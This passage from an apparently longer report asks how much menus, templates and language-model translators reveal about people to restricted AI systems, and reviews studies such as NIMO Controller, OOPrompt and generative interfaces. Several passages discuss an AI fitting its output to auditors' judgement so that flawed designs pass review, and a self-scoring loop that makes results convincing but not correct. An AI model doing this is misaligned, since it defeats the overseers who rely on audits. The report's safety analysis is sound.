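How much a system can infer from such evidence depends partly on its other training data. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI system trained in a virtual environment generated by a program's rules to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. A database of crystals falls somewhere between the two, because the atoms obey physics but people decided which crystals were worth making or simulating.

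A reply under their post raised the opposite worry, that a system without human models would have too little information to be of much use. The reply measures information in bits, where one bit halves a set of possibilities. People want only a few of the many ways a system could behave, so it takes many bits to pick those out. The most useful systems will be those that receive the most bits about what people want and interpret them correctly. But a system with that much information has enough to model people. On this argument, keeping human models out limits how useful a system can be.

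This is only partly right for a closed menu. A user needs very few bits to pick "bulk modulus" from a list, but the designers have already supplied many more through the option's physical definition, labelled structures and trained model. Nearly all of that information is about crystals. So if the task a user wants is on the menu, the menu can specify it in great detail while revealing little about people. The argument is much stronger for something like the wheelchair frame, where success depends partly on what the person in the chair finds comfortable, which nobody can define in terms of atoms.

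Kumar and Garrabrant allow that modelling people might also be the best way to perform well for reasons unrelated to understanding the request. Some human ways of thinking may be worth copying, and it may be hard to copy them without also copying information about what people prefer.

### Counting the bits in a request

If the materials template grew to eight goals, 50 material classes and four constraints, it would allow 8 × 50 × 4 = 1,600 different requests, not counting the typed target number. If the options in each list are equally likely, choosing a goal conveys 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Choosing a material class conveys about 5.6 bits and choosing a constraint conveys 2, so a request conveys about 10.6 bits in total.

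This is the highest possible average, and real requests would convey less because some are more popular than others. If 80 per cent of users keep the preselected constraint and the rest divide evenly among the other three, the constraint slot conveys about 1 bit on average instead of 2. People with unusual wishes reveal the most, because picking one of the other three constraints conveys 3.9 bits, while keeping the default conveys only about 0.3.

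Free text conveys far more information. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had people guess a text one letter at a time. From their guesses, he estimated that ordinary English carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter once the reader has seen the preceding hundred letters. At that rate, a 500-character paragraph contains 300 to 650 bits, about 30 to 60 times as much as a request from the menu. The comparison is rough because chemists' requests are harder to guess than the prose Shannon used.

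Much of the difference can be about people. Consider this invented request:

> I need a magnet material for a cheap hearing aid. Most of our customers are over seventy and drop things, so it mustn't shatter, and my boss will not pay for cobalt again after last year.

The original text has just under 190 characters, so it contains between about 110 and 250 bits. The template reduces it to "magnetic density", "metal alloy" and "low supply-chain risk", leaving out the customers, their age and their clumsiness. The constraint still partly reflects the boss, but nothing in the resulting request connects it to a boss.

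But the number of bits doesn't show what the information is about. The liver enzyme that Amira wanted to study has 490 amino acids of 20 kinds, so its sequence can contain up to about 2,100 bits, over three times as many as the paragraph, but almost all of that information is about a protein. The limit of 10.6 bits holds only for slots with fixed lists, and typed values raise it. A target number with a thousand possible values adds up to 10 bits, which nearly doubles the total for the materials template, and a determined user could hide a message in a long sequence.

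It also holds only for a single request. Thirty requests from the same person could convey about 320 bits, as much as a paragraph, if the system can link them.

### Four places where the information can sit

A menu can hold information about people in four places, and the AI system receives the information from each place at a different point, if at all. This division is the report's own analysis, and no experiment has tested it.

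| Where the information sits | Example from the materials template | When the AI system receives it |
|---|---|---|
| The list as built | Supply-chain risk is an option and repair is not | During training, through the properties its data include |
| The wording of the labels | "Low supply-chain risk" instead of "constraint 2" | Only if the program passes the words on |
| Each choice | Someone asks for an oxide without lead | With every request |
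| The statistics of many choices | Most users keep the default | Only if developers train it on the request log |

The list itself contains little information by this measure. If the designers chose their eight goals from 40 properties they could have offered, there were about 77 million possible lists, so the choice conveys at most 26 bits, however many requests follow. To extract those bits, the system would need information about the 32 properties they left out. A model trained only on crystals has no concept of a village workshop, so it can't detect that the list omits repair. A domain-restricted AI is least able to detect omissions, which critics such as Winner and Nakamura found most revealing.

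A system can learn more from the options that designers did include. The supply-chain score depends on where the mines are and how concentrated the market is, so it can't be derived from physics. A generator like MatterGen only needs to learn which elements score badly. A more capable system might notice that chemically similar elements can have very different scores and infer that something other than chemistry is responsible, but it would still be far from knowing what a buyer fears.

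A menu's labels are easy to hide from a restricted AI. If the program replaces "coating safe for a toddler to chew" with the code 7, a crystal model learns which materials go with 7 and nothing about toddlers. A language model that received the words would connect them with what it had learned about children, lead paint and anxious parents. A model that learns each option from labelled structures loses nothing when it gets codes, because it never used the words. Checking that the words are hidden requires looking at what the program sends. Facebook misrepresented users by storing values that differed from the options on the screen, but a similar difference here would protect them.

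The system must receive each choice to do the task, but it does not need to know who made it, when, or what the same person asked for yesterday. Developers can remove names and times from requests and prevent the system from remembering earlier ones. Without these precautions, limiting what a single request reveals offers little protection, since the system could combine what each user reveals over months.

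A restricted AI could learn the most about people from the statistics of many choices. A log of 10,000 requests contains up to 106,000 bits. A system trained on it could learn which goals are popular, which requests tend to follow each other, and which results made people ask again. It would also draw some wrong conclusions, mistaking a default that most users never looked at for a strong preference, or a makeshift cell membrane for an interest in oleic acid.

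Developers can withhold the log from the system and still read it themselves to decide which options to add. A little information about users then gets back into the menu. This resembles the slow selection that Kumar and Garrabrant expect from repeated debugging, because it acts once per menu revision rather than at every training step.

### Is a record of wanted tasks a human model?

A reasonable objection is that knowing which tasks people want is very different from understanding people. A vending machine's sales record shows that crisps outsell apples, but it doesn't show why, and nobody could use it to talk a customer into buying something.

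The objection is largely right about a narrow system. When Kumar and Garrabrant discuss human models, they mainly mean ways of evaluating what people prefer, such as a model of what people approve of or what looks good to them in the time they have. A system would need that knowledge to get a bad design past an audit. It would learn almost nothing about how magnet inspectors can go wrong from knowing that half of all requests are for magnets.

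Under the broader definition, which includes any representation of what people want or do, a system trained on the log would have a human model, though a very thin one. Whether that matters depends partly on what else the log contains. Suppose the program also records whether each user kept or discarded the result. For 10,000 requests, that adds at most 10,000 bits, less than a tenth of what the requests can contain. But the amount of information is a poor measure of the risk, because these bits are about approval. Developers who train the system to produce results that users keep have begun to fit its designs to the judgement of its auditors, which was the original worry.

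How much a menu reveals about people also depends on what information the system already contains. For a crystal model, "no lead or cadmium" marks a range of compositions to avoid. A general language model already contains a great deal about poisoning, regulation and lawsuits, and the same few bits are enough to make that material relevant. The ceiling of 10.6 bits is therefore reassuring only if the system lacks such material. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's advice to decide early whether a design will include human models. They write that, to the extent that modelling people is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all.

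A very capable system might still infer a lot about people from little evidence. Hubinger's warning that a restricted model could develop models of a wider scope applies here. Nobody has measured how much evidence such a system would need.

### A language model as translator

If menus frustrate people and free text reveals too much about them, one solution is to let people write what they like and have a language model use it to fill in a template. The restricted system receives only the completed template.

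*NIMO Controller* (Yoshikawa and Tamura, 2026) describes software that works roughly this way. It runs a self-driving laboratory, where machines carry out experiments and an algorithm chooses what to try next. Users can build a procedure by dragging blocks on a screen, or type instructions to an AI agent in a chat window. Both methods use the same tools, for actions such as moving a robot arm or drawing up a liquid.

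When a typed request needs several steps, the agent passes it to a second language model, the planner. The planner writes a workflow using the names of the laboratory's tools and parameters. A program then checks every tool, setting and counter against what is available and sends any errors back to the planner to correct. Another program turns the workflow into blocks that the user can inspect and change. Once the user starts the workflow, an ordinary program runs it without further help from a language model.

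In the demonstration, the laboratory mixed red, yellow and blue dye to match a colour. The proportions changed in steps of 5 per cent, which allows 231 mixtures. A robot made four at random, and an optimisation algorithm then used the scores so far to choose the next seven. The algorithm has no explicit information about people and receives only proportions and scores. But the scores come from CIEDE2000, a colour-difference formula designed to follow human perception, so that colour differences with equal scores look roughly equal. Information about human eyesight therefore reaches the algorithm as numbers, much as worries about mines reach MatterGen.

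In this arrangement, the agent and the planner contain the human model, and the optimisation algorithm remains free of it as long as users send their requests through a workflow. The agent can also call the tools directly. Users normally approve each call, but they can turn on automatic approval, in which case a language model is running the experiment itself.

Even the workflow route fails Kumar and Garrabrant's condition that no system with a human model should help to specify the task, because a planner built on a language model models people. In practice, this seems less worrying than a human model inside the system that designs the material. The designing system still has no model of what its auditors like, so if an alloy looks good to them, that is still good evidence that it is good. The planner's translation of the request is harder to audit. The person who wrote about hearing aids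 has to judge whether "metal alloy" and "low supply-chain risk" are what they meant, and the planner may be good at proposing entries that people accept. Users may also leave its suggestions in place for the same reasons that they keep defaults.

Yoshikawa and Tamura tested how well language models translate, using ten typical procedures, each described once in detail and once briefly. They counted a translation as correct if its sequence of tool calls and settings matched the expected one. Two commercial models, and some of the six that ran on a local machine, got every procedure right. When the models had to write the workflow file directly instead of filling in a checked structure, none of the local ones got every procedure right. These are strong results for clear instructions. But even the brief descriptions named the tools and the order of the steps, so the models had to guess very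 little about what anyone meant, much less than they would with a request like the one about hearing aids.

Adding a translator doesn't add options to the menu. Yoshikawa and Tamura limited their workflow language to certain structures and the available tools, so that a faulty plan cannot do anything outside them. The outcome of each experiment must reach the optimisation algorithm as a single number, so someone who wants an alloy to be both strong and cheap has to decide how much to pay for extra strength before the algorithm can start. The restriction leaves this decision about people outside the algorithm.

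A translator can also hide the limits of a menu. Users can see that plastics are missing from a list of 50 material classes, but if they type "a tough plastic" instead, they might get the nearest alloy and never learn why. NIMO Controller shows the filled-in blocks before the run, which gives users a chance to notice the substitution, but only if they can read the blocks. When 21 school students tried the system at a science museum in Tokyo, they gave it an average usability score of 71.8 out of 100, slightly above the usual 68. Their least favourable answers were about needing technical support and having a lot to learn first.

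### Prompts that users inherit and edit

Some designers use templates to organise requests to a general language model, without meaning to keep out information about people. The slots they choose are often about people.

*When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict grammar for prompts, the instructions people give to a language model. A converter, itself a language model, rewrites ordinary text to fit the grammar, and a checking tool looks for mistakes in structure and variable types. A prompt can have optional sections for constraints, data types, variables and the steps of the work. The only compulsory section is the persona, which must state a role for the model to play, such as a medical expert.

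Requiring a role makes sense if the model already contains descriptions of how doctors talk, because naming the role selects among them. The same slot would be useless in the materials template, since a crystal model can't behave like a doctor. In Xing and colleagues' proposed scheme, the converter and the model that carries out the prompt both contain a model of people. The grammar makes requests easier to check without reducing what the system knows about people.

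In *OOPrompt*, Xu, Ma and Chen (2026) borrow from object-oriented programming, where new objects inherit features from a general class. A user starts with a rough request or picks a ready-made template such as "text generator". A language model breaks the request into properties like topic, tone and length, which the user can edit, delete or rank. The finished prompt goes to a chatbot, and the user can save and adapt it for the next task.

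Xu and colleagues first tried a simple version with 20 people, nearly all students and all familiar with or interested in prompting. Fourteen strongly approved of the general idea. Five always deleted some of the properties that came with the "text generator" template as soon as they had created a prompt, because those properties were too general or did not fit their task. In the pension and organ-donor studies, by contrast, many people kept the default. Xu's participants may have been quicker to reject the inherited properties because they could see them and were already thinking about the task. Several also asked for a way to exclude things, and one explained that people know what they don't want even when they don't know what they want.

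The later version suggests properties that users haven't mentioned, which a closed menu can't do. For a trip to Los Angeles, it might propose adding a daily pace. One participant suggested that if someone asks for a short story about animals, the system could infer that audience and occasion might matter too. These suggestions draw on a model of people, because the requests don't mention pace or audience.

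Eight of the original participants came back to test this version. Seven preferred it to ordinary prompting for planning a retreat for 50 people, and all eight generally agreed that it helped them express things they might have overlooked. This evidence is weaker than it looks because everyone did each task with ordinary prompting first, so they had already thought about the retreat when they used OOPrompt. Xu and colleagues chose this order because people who used OOPrompt first would have known what to put in an ordinary prompt afterwards. A second group working in the opposite order would have shown how much practice contributed. The participants also found that the tool suited some tasks better than others, and it did poorly when they had to develop an argument.

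In OOPrompt, both the saved prompts and the language model hold information about people. A prompt that someone has edited over several months is a record of their tastes, and every new task that inherits from it sends part of that record to the chatbot.

### Menus that a language model writes

A language model can also write the menu. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a user types a question and receives a small web application instead of a block of text. Someone who asks how to learn the piano might get a practice tool with keys to press.

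The language model first lists requirements, including the user's main goal and the features that would help. It then outlines the user's expected path through the application, which for a question about quantum physics runs from a home page through tutorials to a simulation and a glossary. Next it specifies how each button and panel should respond, and writes the code. Finally, it writes a scoring scheme for this question, rates several versions of the application, and improves the best one until it scores at least 90 out of 100 or five rounds have passed.

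Akrich described designers who imagine a user and build the object to suit that user. Here a language model does both within one request, and it writes down the imagined user as a list of requirements and an expected path. A researcher can read the list and path to learn the assumptions built into the interface, which Waldman could not do with most state forms. However, these documents record what the model generated and may not reveal why.

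Chen and colleagues compared their applications with ordinary chat on 100 questions, with three people judging each pair. Judges preferred the application 84 per cent of the time when the same model, Claude 3.7, wrote the chat answers, and 69 per cent of the time when GPT-4o did. The preference was strongest for data analysis and disappeared for advanced machine learning. Because the judges only chose the answer they liked better, the results do not show that anyone learnt more or made fewer mistakes. Claude 3.7 also wrote the questions, although Chen and colleagues report similar advantages with questions from real users.

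The scoring loop is especially relevant to Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about audits. In each round, the model searches for a version that scores better on its own estimate of what a good answer to this user would be. The final judges also go by what looks good to them. The two standards may coincide, and a mismatch does little harm in a piano tool. But for a scientific task with a hidden flaw, the loop could make the result more convincing without making it more correct.

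A designer could put a generated interface in front of a restricted system, as long as each option corresponded to something the system could do. The generator would contain the human model. A fixed menu is the same for everyone and conveys its 26 bits once, but a generated menu would reflect what a particular user had just asked for. If the program passed the whole list to the restricted system along with the choice, the list itself would carry information about that user. The program could avoid this by passing on only a code for the chosen option.

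### Habits in free text

The case for free text depends on people using the freedom it gives them. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, looked for signs of this in 139,535 chatbot sessions by 7,955 users, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. They took the first message of each session and separated the task, such as writing a story or fixing some code, from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you help me". They then measured how similar each part was to what the same user had written before.

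For the 2,032 most persistent users, the number of different tasks kept rising steadily, while the number of ways of phrasing a request soon levelled off. The curves that Zhu and colleagues fitted give these averages:

| Sessions so far | Different kinds of task | Different ways of phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

People who faced an empty box had come to reuse a small set of phrasings, much like a menu they had written themselves. The number of kinds of message depends on how different two messages must be to count as separate kinds, but the pattern held for a wide range of cut-offs. When Zhu and colleagues shuffled the order of each user's sessions, the tendency for successive messages to become more alike almost vanished, so the tendency was not just a result of having more messages to compare.

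Users tended to keep their early wording. Those who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions used it in 29 per cent of later ones, compared with 2.5 per cent for everyone else. Part of this gap must come from some people being polite in every session. The link remained strong in a statistical model that allowed for differences between users, but Zhu and colleagues say that their data cannot establish causes. Most of their users were also trying out chatbots when these were new, and people with years of practice may behave differently. But the phrasing of 246 users became more varied again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4.

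These habits restrict people much less than a closed menu does. After 20 sessions, the average user was still bringing new kinds of task to the chatbot, which the materials template prevents. A person who always begins "write me a" can finish the sentence however they like. The study looked only at what people typed, so it can't show whether they had stopped thinking of requests that seemed hard to put into words.

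Users did not converge on a common style. Even after Zhu and colleagues removed the tasks from the messages, phrasing differed more between two users than between one user's successive messages. On their scale, where 0 means identical, the average distance was about 0.16 between users and 0.08 to 0.11 within one user's messages. Phrasing may therefore help to identify who is writing, but Zhu and colleagues did not try to identify anyone, and a difference in averages is far from enough to do so. An AI system that receives free text receives the user's phrasing in every message, whatever the task. Choosing from a menu removes that phrasing, and so does a translator that passes on only the completed template.
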